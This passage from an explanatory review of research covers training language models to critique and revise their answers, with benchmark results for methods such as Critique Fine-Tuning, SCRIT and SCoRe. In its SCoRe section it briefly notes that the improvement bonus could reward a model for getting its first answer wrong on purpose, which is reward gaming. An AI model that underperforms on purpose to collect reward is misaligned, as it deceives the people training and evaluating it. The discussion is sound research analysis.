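loss = −[ log P(y′ | x, y, p) + log P(y, p, y′ | x) ]

The first term trains the model to write the revision after reading its first answer and the control phrase. In the second term, the model reads only the question and learns to write everything else, including the first answer, the phrase and the revision. It therefore learns to imitate its own wrong answers, which SELF and Self-Critique Fine-Tuning avoid. Only the second term gives the model practice in judging its work, because there it learns to write "Wait, this response is not correct" by itself after a wrong answer.

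These are the average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics and programming:

| What the model trained on | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| Its own right answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Its own revisions | 57.6% | 50.3% |

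Training on revisions did best for both models, even though the other methods used 15,000 questions and at least as many generated texts. It beat training on right answers by 3.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Olmo.

However, the trained model also wrote much more. On AIME 2024, the average length of Qwen's answers rose from 3,708 tokens to 8,458, because the model now often declared its first attempt wrong and began again within the same answer. The 57.6% therefore includes some self-correction without outside help, but it also reflects more than twice as much reasoning per question. He and colleagues do not report how the model trained on right answers would have done with a similar amount. (A second phase of training later shortened the answers again.)

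To measure revision separately from judging, they had Qwen answer AIME 2024 questions, added the control phrase that marked each answer as right or wrong, and let the model revise. Revision raised accuracy by 1.1 points before training (from 59.6% to 60.7%) and by 5.0 points after training (from 66.7% to 71.7%). Because the model didn't have to judge its own answers, *h* = 1 and *f* = 0 in the gain formula.

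The model may not even have used its failed attempts. He and colleagues conclude that it learned to correct them "rather than simply resampling", but they do not report what happens if the model just answers the failed questions again from scratch. The paper also reports that the trained model, given eight attempts per problem, got 66.7% of its attempts right and solved 86.7% of the problems at least once. If both figures describe the same attempts, a fresh try at every failed question would add between 3 and 17 points, depending on how the failures were spread over the problems. The measured gain was 5.0 points, near the bottom of that range.

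The same estimate for the untrained model starts at just under 3 points, more than the 1.1 points it gained by revising. Seeing a wrong solution seems to have held the model back, unless the model also made some right answers wrong while rephrasing them. Training may have taught it mainly to follow the control phrase and start over.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen with each term of the loss alone:

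| Loss | Average on eight benchmarks | AIME 2024, first answer | AIME 2024, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| First term only (revision) | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Second term only (whole sequence) | 56.4% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Both | 57.6% | 66.7% | 71.7% |

The first term produced most of the model's skill in revising, and the second produced most of its improvement in ordinary answering. Practice at revising on request did not by itself make the model much better at answering alone. Kumar and colleagues got poor results in 2024 from fine-tuning on similar data, so the choice of loss may matter a good deal.

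### How much the filter contributes

A smaller experiment by He and colleagues isolates the effect of the known answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In this experiment, the model did write critiques of its earlier attempts before refining them.

| What Qwen2.5-7B trained on | Examples | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 41.0% |
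| Its own revisions, unfiltered | 6,500 | 52.9% |
| Its own right first answers | 6,200 | 55.2% |
| Right answers by Llama 70B | 6,500 | 60.5% |
| Right answers by GPT-4o | 5,400 | 61.7% |
| Its own revisions, only right ones | 5,900 | 63.0% |

Filtering added 10 points. Unfiltered revisions were worse training data than the model's own correct first answers, while filtered revisions were about as good as a stronger model's answers. Correct answers with bad reasoning are probably rarer in Countdown than in geometry, because Countdown solutions are easy to check by program and the reasoning is short.

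### Showing the critic a solution first

Filtering a model's critiques leaves few useful ones if the model approves nearly every wrong answer to hard problems. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found this behaviour in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and call it rubber-stamping. Their method, SCRIT, gives the model a correct solution while it writes the critique. The model first analyses that solution, then checks another one step by step until it finds an error. It then gives a verdict and writes a correction. The training examples leave out the correct solution, so the model has to learn to write the same critique without it.

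A model that sees the reference answer while writing a critique can rely on it instead of finding the actual error. In some critiques, the model approved every earlier step and then called the final one wrong because the result differed from the reference. To remove these, Tang and colleagues had the same model review each correction without the reference and kept a critique only if the correction passed. The final check therefore depended on the model's own judgment, even though its habit of approving wrong solutions was the original problem. Still, in a test with 10,000 examples, leaving out this review lowered the score for finding errors from 40.2 to 37.2.

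The known answers were not entirely reliable either. Another Qwen model produced them, and a reward model filtered them for trustworthiness. When people checked a sample of 100, about 85% were right.

Of 665,000 solutions, 51% yielded a critique that passed the filter. The share was 92% for GSM8K problems and 27% for olympiad problems. Any filter of this kind over-represents problems the model can already solve, leaving fewer examples of those where it most needs to learn to recognize its mistakes.

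Tang and colleagues compared their method, in which the model sees a solution while writing its critique, with two others on the same problems. With 170,000 training examples, their method led to successful corrections in 58.3% of cases, against about 55.1% when the model wrote critiques without seeing a solution. The third method, in which the model planted errors in correct solutions and then critiqued them, did worst, at 49.0%, because the planted errors were simple and repetitive. McAleese and colleagues had avoided that problem by having people plant subtle bugs.

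The benefit depended heavily on whose solutions the trained model was correcting:

| Solutions to correct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions only | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Right and wrong solutions in balance | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| The original model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The figures are averages over eight tests. For the model's own solutions, most of the 1.2-point gain came from one test, a set of science and mathematics questions on which accuracy rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The average gain on the other seven was about 0.2 points. SCRIT's corpus contained solutions by seven other models, so the model had little direct practice at finding its own errors.

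*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also gave the critic information that the student would not have. The prompt stated whether the answer was right and instructed the critic not to mention having been told. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, rather than the student, wrote the first answers, the critiques and the revisions. Revisions of wrong answers stayed in the training set only if they matched the known answer. The full set had just 1,730 examples, including ordinary solutions to preserve the student's ability to answer directly.

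The student has to judge its own answers, unlike the model in He and colleagues' revision test. It answers, critiques a summary of its answer, and revises until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit (three rounds for the 7B model). On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 57.3% on its first answers, 62.7% after one round and about 66.5% after further rounds, a gain of nearly three problems out of 30 without outside information. The 32B version rose only from 77.7% to 79.8%, and further rounds did not help.

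The 7B model's average over five tests rose from 51.1% to 61.9%, compared with 53.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. Much of this gain comes from GPQA, where the score rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. Wang and colleagues measured 47.1% on GPQA Diamond for the same model before any training. GPQA questions have four options, so 20.7% is worse than random guessing, and many of the original model's answers were probably unfinished or unreadable. Xu and colleagues took a single answer per GPQA question and always chose the most probable next token, which can get reasoning models stuck repeating themselves. Without GPQA, the average rose from 58.7% to 66.3%, and the lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 8.0 points to 4.9.

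## Whether learning to critique improves first answers

Learning to criticise solutions might make a model better at solving problems, even if it never revises an answer. In SELF, adding critiques to the training data raised Vicuna's first-answer accuracy by only 0.9 points. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) reported much larger gains from training on critiques alone.

### Training on critiques alone

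Critique Fine-Tuning gives the model a question and a possibly wrong answer from another source, and trains it to write a teacher's critique of that answer. The only loss term is −log P(c | x, y), the first of SELF's three. This loss doesn't train the model to answer questions, but at test time the model answers directly, without critique or revision.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of the collection is mathematics, and the rest covers subjects such as physics, chemistry and business. Other language models had extracted and tidied the answers, but nobody had checked them. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged 56% of the answers right. One answer said that mitosis, a type of cell division, produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique explained that meiosis, a different process, produces them, and concluded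 that the answer was wrong.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on 50,000 answers of three kinds. These are the average first-answer scores on six mathematics tests:

| What the model trained on | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original WebInstruct answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o judged right | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
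| GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Critiques beat the best alternative by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. Two of the six tests have only 30 and 40 problems, but without them the leads are slightly larger, at 4.6, 11.2 and 7.1 points. The researchers used scores on MATH-500, whose problems overlap with one of the six tests, to choose which saved version of each model to report. They did this for every method, so this choice probably explains little of the difference.

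A bigger concern is that ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline. Training Qwen2.5-7B on GPT-4o's answers made it slightly worse, so part of critique training's lead came from avoiding that drop. Still, critique training raised all three models well above their starting scores. On five tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.2% after 8 GPU-hours of critique training, while SimpleRL, a reinforcement-learning method that started from the same model, averaged 50.9% after 1,152 GPU-hours.

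### Other teachers, answers and lengths

The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques of WebInstruct answers | 57.1% |
| The same, but only critiques about as long as ordinary answers | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the student's own answers | 55.1% |
| The full set of critiques mixed with 50,000 worked solutions | 54.8% |
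| GPT-4o-mini's critiques of WebInstruct answers | 52.0% |

The choice of teacher made the most difference, but training on critiques by GPT-4o-mini, the weaker teacher, still led to a slightly higher score than training on GPT-4o's own answers (50.4%). The critiques' greater length explains little of their advantage.

Using the student's own answers helped in TriPosT but not in Critique Fine-Tuning. In TriPosT, the student learns to write the attempts as well as repair them, so it matters whether the mistakes are typical of that student, whereas in Critique Fine-Tuning the student only reads the answers.

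The critiques also didn't have to be very accurate. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of them and found errors in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o repeated a faulty simplification from a solution to a quadratic equation and approved the result.

In repeats of the experiment with two mathematics collections, models trained on critiques scored 53.3% and 53.2%, while those trained on the original answers scored 37.5% and 47.3%. These comparisons are less informative because they don't include a model trained on GPT-4o's answers.

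### A better solver but not a better self-critic

Wang and colleagues also had the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B critique its own answers at test time, in two ways. In the first, it wrote a solution, a critique and, if necessary, a corrected solution in one response. In the second, it judged its solution separately and started again if it found a fault, with at most eight attempts.

Neither method helped. When the model answered once, always choosing the most probable next token, it scored 80.2% on MATH and 42.3% on Minerva-Math, a test of university-level problems. The best scores with self-critique were 77.9% and 38.2%. Part of this drop came from the randomness required to vary the model's attempts. But even with equal randomness, self-critique scored lower than answering once in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were gains of 0.2 and 0.5 points on Minerva-Math.

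The second method allows a rough check on the model's judgement. Suppose the model solves a given problem with probability a on each independent attempt, and rejects a share h of its wrong answers and f of its right ones. The chance that an answer it accepts is right is then

a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

which exceeds a whenever h is greater than f. Starting again should therefore help if the model rejects wrong answers even slightly more often than right ones. The lack of any gain suggests that its verdicts were close to useless on the problems it sometimes solved and sometimes didn't.

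Critique training made the model better at answering questions, but the model could not reliably judge its own answers. In one problem, Chandra pairs a bowl with a glass, choosing from four bowls and four glasses, with each set in four different colours. When checking answers for the number of possible pairs, the model once approved 1 and another time rejected the correct answer, 16.

### Three possible explanations

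Why would practice at criticism help a model solve problems? There are at least three possibilities:

- **Better reasoning to imitate.** A critique often contains part of a correct solution, written by a stronger model. The student may learn from that content, as it would from any good explanation.
- **Contrast.** The student sees a mistake next to an account of what is wrong with it. This may teach it to avoid errors that correct solutions never mention.
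- **Regularisation.** A regulariser is anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too narrowly. Judging and solving use the same weights, so learning to judge may push the model towards a more general grasp of the problems.

The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, because GPT-4o wrote both the answers and the critiques. It doesn't rule that explanation out, since a critique may explain the difficult point more fully than a solution does. To separate the explanations, researchers would need training data that leaves out the teacher's reasoning, the mistake or the explanation of the mistake.

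### Six hundred critiques of one problem

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (June 2025), Wang, Nie and colleagues built a corpus of critiques about a single problem. A corpus that narrow can't pass on much of a teacher's mathematical knowledge. Ten open models each wrote 10 solutions to the problem, and seven stronger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, critiqued all 100. The researchers removed faulty critiques and trimmed the rest, leaving 600.

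As a control, they had the same seven teachers solve the problem themselves and kept 600 correct solutions. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| What the model trained on | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.1% | 27.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| 600 correct solutions to one problem | 18.5% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 24.6% |
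| Solutions to 40,900 problems | 22.2% | 28.9% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 critiques for one problem | 32.8% | 42.2% | 21.7% | 36.0% |

Training on critiques improved every model, while training on correct solutions made them all worse. Both sets of training data used the same teachers, problem and number of examples, so access to a stronger model's reasoning can't fully explain the difference. The control is imperfect because a model trained on the same question 600 times, always with the same answer, may memorise that answer, whereas the critiques respond to 100 different solutions.

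The size of the gains also suggests that the critiques mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Reinforcement learning on one problem had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a similar level, 40.2%. Wang and colleagues cite research in which even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama models. They also cite other researchers' more careful evaluation, in which the 7B model scored 32.2% before critique training. Using that score as the baseline reduces the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 4.2 points.

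The effect of problem difficulty slightly supports the contrast explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.0% on MATH-500 after training on a problem that was of medium difficulty for it, and 72.4% after training on an easy one. The researchers suggest that a medium problem produces a better balance of right and wrong solutions to criticise.

### Verdicts without explanations

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (October 2025), Yu, Xia and colleagues removed language from the experiment. They trained tiny transformers, the kind of network that language models use, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and wrote only digits and symbols. To multiply 23 by 45, for example, such a model can rewrite 23 × 45 + 0 as 23 × 40 + 115, and then as 23 × 0 + 1035.

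The models first learned from correct worked solutions. They then attempted problems themselves, and a program marked each of their steps as right or wrong. In a further stage of training, they learned to predict these marks while continuing to practise on the worked solutions. Some models learned a single mark for each step, and others a detailed set of marks for its parts. The table shows accuracy on the harder problems within the range of the training data, with the models solving problems without checking their steps:

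| Task and model size | No verification training | Single marks | Detailed marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1M | 2.0% | 52.7% | 2.2% |
| Multiplication, 4M | 37.3% | 56.9% | 43.4% |
| Multiplication, 16M | 65.9% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Sudoku, 1M | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Sudoku, 4M | 3.3% | 40.9% | 5.2% |
| Sudoku, 16M | 48.8% | 50.1% | 46.9% |

Verification training raised accuracy on at least one difficulty level, and lowered it on none, for 9 of 12 models. These models had no teacher's explanations to learn from, so the gains cannot have come from imitating better reasoning. Yu and colleagues propose that learning to verify acts as a regulariser, and suggest that single marks have a stronger effect because they are harder to predict.

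The extra practice on worked solutions might explain some of the improvement, but two other results make it unlikely to explain all of it. The models that learned detailed marks also practised on the worked solutions, yet the smallest one hardly improved at multiplication. When the researchers gave the smallest model reinforcement learning instead of verification training, it reached only 11.6% on the same multiplication problems.

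The experiment doesn't separate regularisation from contrast, because the marks also identify which of a model's own steps are wrong. Most of the benefit had also disappeared at 16 million parameters, so the results may not apply to language models hundreds of times larger.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, tested a similar idea on larger models. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 4B and 8B on programming problems, and turned 20% of the problems into judging tasks. In a judging task, the model reads a problem and a program, then reasons about whether the program is correct and gives a verdict. It is rewarded if the verdict matches the test results, regardless of its reasoning. The programs came from a model that solved fewer of the problems than Qwen3 4B, and the correct verdicts came from tests, so neither gave the trained models a stronger model's reasoning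 to learn from.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's average on five coding scores from 44.8% to 45.7%, and adding judging tasks raised it to 47.2%. The 8B model's average rose from 48.0% to 49.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 51.5% with judging tasks. Ruan and colleagues selected the reported versions by their performance on one of these benchmarks. Excluding that benchmark, judging tasks improved the average over ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.2 points for the 4B model and 1.9 for the 8B model. On four kinds of logic puzzle, the 4B model scored 48.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.8% with judging tasks. Its reasoning was also longer after training on judging tasks, which may account for some of these gains.

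Training on judging helped only when the model also trained on solving problems. With half the problems turned into judging tasks, the 4B model averaged 46.2%. With all of them turned into judging tasks, it averaged 44.5%, slightly below its score before training. Ruan and colleagues think a model trained only to judge loses practice at writing complete programs. The base models in Critique Fine-Tuning improved without any such practice, but they had much more to gain from learning to respond to questions at all.

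The trained 4B model wrote 10 programs for each problem and judged each one 64 times. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve its score. The model in *Critique Fine-Tuning* also did not benefit from its own judgement after training.

### Explained mistakes in agents

An agent takes a series of actions, so a teacher can correct one bad action and leave the rest alone. Researchers can therefore test whether an explanation adds anything to the correction. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026), using customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The students were three Gemma 4 models and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B.

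Each student attempted the training tasks, and Gemma 4 31B reviewed every action. The reviewer could see information that the students lacked, such as the correct actions. For each mistake it wrote a corrected action and a short critique in the student's voice, such as "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation". The researchers then trained the students in different ways on the same mistakes. These are the average success rates over four students and two sets of tasks, with no critiques at test time:

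| What the student learned to write after a mistake | Mistake visible? | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 42.8% |
| The corrected action | No | 51.2% |
| The corrected action | Yes | 52.5% |
| The critique | Yes | 57.4% |
| The critique, then the corrected action | Yes | 59.5% |

Showing the mistake without explaining it changed the Gemma models' average by only 0.1 points, but it raised Nemotron's scores by 5.5 points on both sets of tasks. Contrasting a wrong action with a right one therefore seems to have little effect by itself, at least for Gemma.

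Training on critiques alone beat training on visible corrections alone in all eight combinations of student and task. The average lead was 5.0 points, or 3.1 points without Nemotron's result on WebShop. A critique can imply the correct action, as the example about verification does, so the students trained on critiques alone still learned something about what to do.

The quality of the critiques mattered. On the customer-service tasks, the three smaller students averaged 53.0% when trained on both critiques and corrections. When the reviewer no longer saw the additional information, the students averaged 45.5%, about the same as the 45.9% from training on well-informed corrections alone. This drop is hard to explain if critique writing is mainly a regulariser, though the corrections also became less reliable.

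Gemma 4 31B also improved when it was both reviewer and student. Critiques and corrections together raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. These gains were 2.7 and 1.4 points larger than those from corrected actions alone. The student improved without a stronger model to learn from, but it benefited from a reviewer that had access to the goal of each task.

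### Critique methods under one protocol

In September 2026, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, compared several of these methods on the same model and tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on software problems and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues:

| Method | What the model learned to write | Issues solved |
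|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 44.2% |
| Critique Fine-Tuning | Another model's critiques of its attempts | 46.0% |
| Self-Critique Fine-Tuning | Its own critiques and successful revisions | 46.8% |
| Simple self-distillation | Its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts that earned more reward | 48.0% |
| Retrospection | Its own explanations of its attempts | 49.2% |

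Light and colleagues had to adapt the critique methods to agents. For Critique Fine-Tuning, a teacher model, gpt-6-luna, critiqued the student's latest attempts using the test results. For Self-Critique Fine-Tuning, which had earlier improved the first answers of a 7B reasoning model, they kept only revisions that passed the tests.

The model trained with Critique Fine-Tuning solved about 9 more issues than the untrained model, and the one trained with Self-Critique Fine-Tuning solved about 13 more. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of issues, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Neither critique method did better than self-distillation, which uses no critiques and doesn't check whether attempts succeeded. The large gains on mathematics tests may therefore depend on starting with base models that still have a lot to learn about answering questions.

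Retrospection resembles critique training. After each attempt, the model writes a short paragraph about an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies. For example, after fixing a naming conflict in one function but missing the same conflict in another, the model recommended checking related functions. It trains only on this text and the reasoning that leads up to it, then makes new attempts and explains those. The model scored 49.2% even when the researchers withheld the final test results, though it could still see the output of any tests it had run itself.

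Light and colleagues also examined how this training changed the probability of individual steps in old attempts, which GPT-6 Astra labelled correct or incorrect. After ten rounds of retrospection, 32% of correct steps and 21% of incorrect ones had become more probable, although the model had never trained on the steps themselves. After ten rounds of reinforcement learning, the shares were 44% and 45%. The explanations seem to have taught the model something about which of its actions were good. This fits the contrast explanation better than a general regularising effect.

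## Why copying corrections often fails to teach correction

Several of the models described so far gave better answers after critique training, but revising those answers helped little. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an explanation that is still influential. They argued that a model can imitate thousands of corrections without learning to correct itself, and that reinforcement learning works better.

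They studied self-correction without a written critique. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a problem from the MATH collection, read an instruction that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The instruction didn't reveal whether the first answer was right. From many such transcripts, the researchers built two corpora:

- **Successful corrections.** They kept only the transcripts in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, fine-tuned on them, and repeated the process for three rounds. This follows an earlier method called STaR.
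- **Pairs.** They took a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem and joined them, as if the right one were a revision of the wrong one.

They also made a version of each corpus with added examples in which both answers were right. These are the results on 500 test problems:

| What Gemini 1.5 Flash trained on | First answer | Revised answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
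| No further training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus both-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus both-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Every example of a successful correction shows a wrong answer changing, so the model got no practice in leaving a right answer alone, and after training it changed right answers to wrong ones more often. Adding examples in which both the first and the revised answer were right cut the rate of this damage from 19.6% to 2.2%, but also halved the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers. When such examples were added to the training data that paired wrong answers with right ones, the model stopped both correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones.

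Training on pairs without them gave the largest net gain, 1.8 points. The model corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 18 right ones to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before fine-tuning, it had already corrected 23, so fine-tuning changed how often the model kept right answers much more than how often it fixed wrong ones.

### Correcting an older model's mistakes

Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons for these results. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it handles in use. As in SELF, the model made the mistakes in the corpus before training, and training then changes which mistakes it makes.

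To test this, the researchers tracked the model as it trained on pairs. They had it revise both a fixed set of first answers from the original model and its own new first answers. Its correction rate on the fixed answers rose, though only slightly on problems outside the training set, but its correction rate on its own answers fell substantially. Its first-answer accuracy had barely changed, so the fall probably wasn't just because the model had run out of easy mistakes to fix.

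A programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro shows the same mismatch. Training on pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that it could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, revising its own programs raised the untrained model's accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7% but lowered the trained model's from 56.1% to 54.3%. These HumanEval changes amount to only a few problems, but the 12.5-point gain in repairing another model's programs did not carry over to the model's own.

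### Answering once and leaving it alone

The other reason is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing. Kumar and colleagues detected this by measuring edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the first answer into the second, divided by the combined length of the two answers. A score of 0 means the second answer is an exact copy of the first. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote much of its answer, while the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

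Collapse is possible because two strategies do equally well on the training problems. The model can learn to improve its answer on the second attempt, or it can learn the right answer and give it twice. Only the first strategy helps with a new problem that the model gets wrong, but the training data doesn't favour it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning showed the same weakness as imitation. In this method, the model answers twice and training makes rewarded second answers more probable. The model always practised on its own latest answers, so distribution shift was not a problem. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers.

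### Rewarding the improvement

SCoRe, a proposed remedy, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer and heavily penalises any change in how the model writes its first answers. The model cannot increase its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the total reward is

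r₁ + r₂ + α·(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, for illustration, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus makes spoiling a right answer the worst outcome. It also makes a wrong answer followed by a right one worth more than two right answers, so a model could in principle profit by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That does not seem to have happened, since first-answer accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with or without the bonus:

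| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe's first stage, then fine-tuning on successful corrections | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

When revising, the SCoRe model corrected 29 of the 500 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, a difference well beyond chance. In one of the corrected answers, the model had to find the remainder when 4·6·8 is divided by 7. It first calculated the product as 192 and gave the remainder as 1. In its revision, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got 24 and then the correct answer, 3.

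Of the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points, 11.2 come from no longer losing accuracy by revising, so the gain is less impressive than it sounds. The more useful comparison is with reinforcement learning on single answers, which reached 61.8% without revision. SCoRe's revised answers scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems. On HumanEval, revision helped much more, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

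SCoRe also made better use of extra computation. Taking the most common answer among 32 independent solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

### Reflection that rarely changes the answer

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and newer reasoning models check their work inside one long chain of thought. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what this checking achieves. The study used a language model to mark each line that stated a candidate answer, and counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they reviewed.

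In eight reasoning models, over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

The researchers then tested whether examples of correction would teach a model to correct. For about 6,000 problems, they collected two chains of thought by Qwen3-8B. One contained a wrong candidate that the model later corrected, and in the other every candidate was right. They fine-tuned two models on different mixtures of these chains:

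| Problems with a correction in the training text | Llama 3.1 8B: chance of correction | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B: chance of correction | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

The chance of correction, meaning the probability that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong, stayed flat for both models. Training with a correction in every example was therefore no better than training without any corrections.

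In a related experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the amount of reflection by cutting chains of thought off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on the longest chains scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of these points and reflection for 0.3. The researchers suggest that training on long chains exposes a model to several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it choose a good one at the start.

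This is strong evidence that reflective text can improve a model without teaching it to correct its answers. But Qwen3-8B made the mistakes in the training chains, so distribution shift alone might explain the flat results. The measure also misses corrections that a model makes before it first states an answer, such as fixing a slip halfway through a calculation, and counts them towards first-answer accuracy instead.

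Reflection can still help. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at the point a small detector flagged as its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continued reasoning had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors the model made when stopped early. But *FoE*, by Jiang, Dong and colleagues, reports that the first solution in a chain of thought tends to be the best and that later alternatives can do harm.

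Kang and colleagues also found evidence against simply preferring reinforcement learning. They compared two reasoning models before and after this training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the 7B model and 4.6 for the 32B model, while the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Does imitation leave out the decision?

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a reason why imitation fails. They divide a model's behaviour into sampling (writing a solution) and deciding (accepting the solution or trying again). They hypothesise that fine-tuning mainly trains sampling, while reinforcement learning trains both.

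The argument starts from the probability of a whole chain of thought:

log P(chain) = Σ log P(solution) + Σ log P(decision)

The researchers liken fine-tuning to a penalty for departing from the training text. Each token adds one term to the penalty, so a solution contributes hundreds of terms, while a decision, which they treat as a single token, contributes only one. The long solutions therefore outweigh the short decisions. Reinforcement learning multiplies the whole sum by one number, the advantage, which is how much better the chain did than the model's average on that problem. The researchers call the credit balanced because the advantage applies equally to solutions and decisions.

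Solutions outweigh decisions just as heavily in reinforcement learning, however, because the advantage also multiplies hundreds of terms for each solution and one for each decision. Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in that the advantage can be negative. If a model accepts a wrong answer, reinforcement learning makes that decision less probable. Fine-tuning only makes the text in its examples more probable, and it never responds to the bad decisions that the model itself would make. The hypothesis may therefore be right even though this proof doesn't establish it.

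The researchers tested it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They fine-tuned one copy on direct solutions and another on solutions with mistakes and retries, and trained a third by reinforcement learning. Each test had 100 problems:

| Digits in the two numbers | Untrained | Direct solutions | Solutions with retries | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
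| 3 and 3 | 74% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 and 5 | 5% | 6% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 and 6 | 1% | 2% | 49% | 90% |
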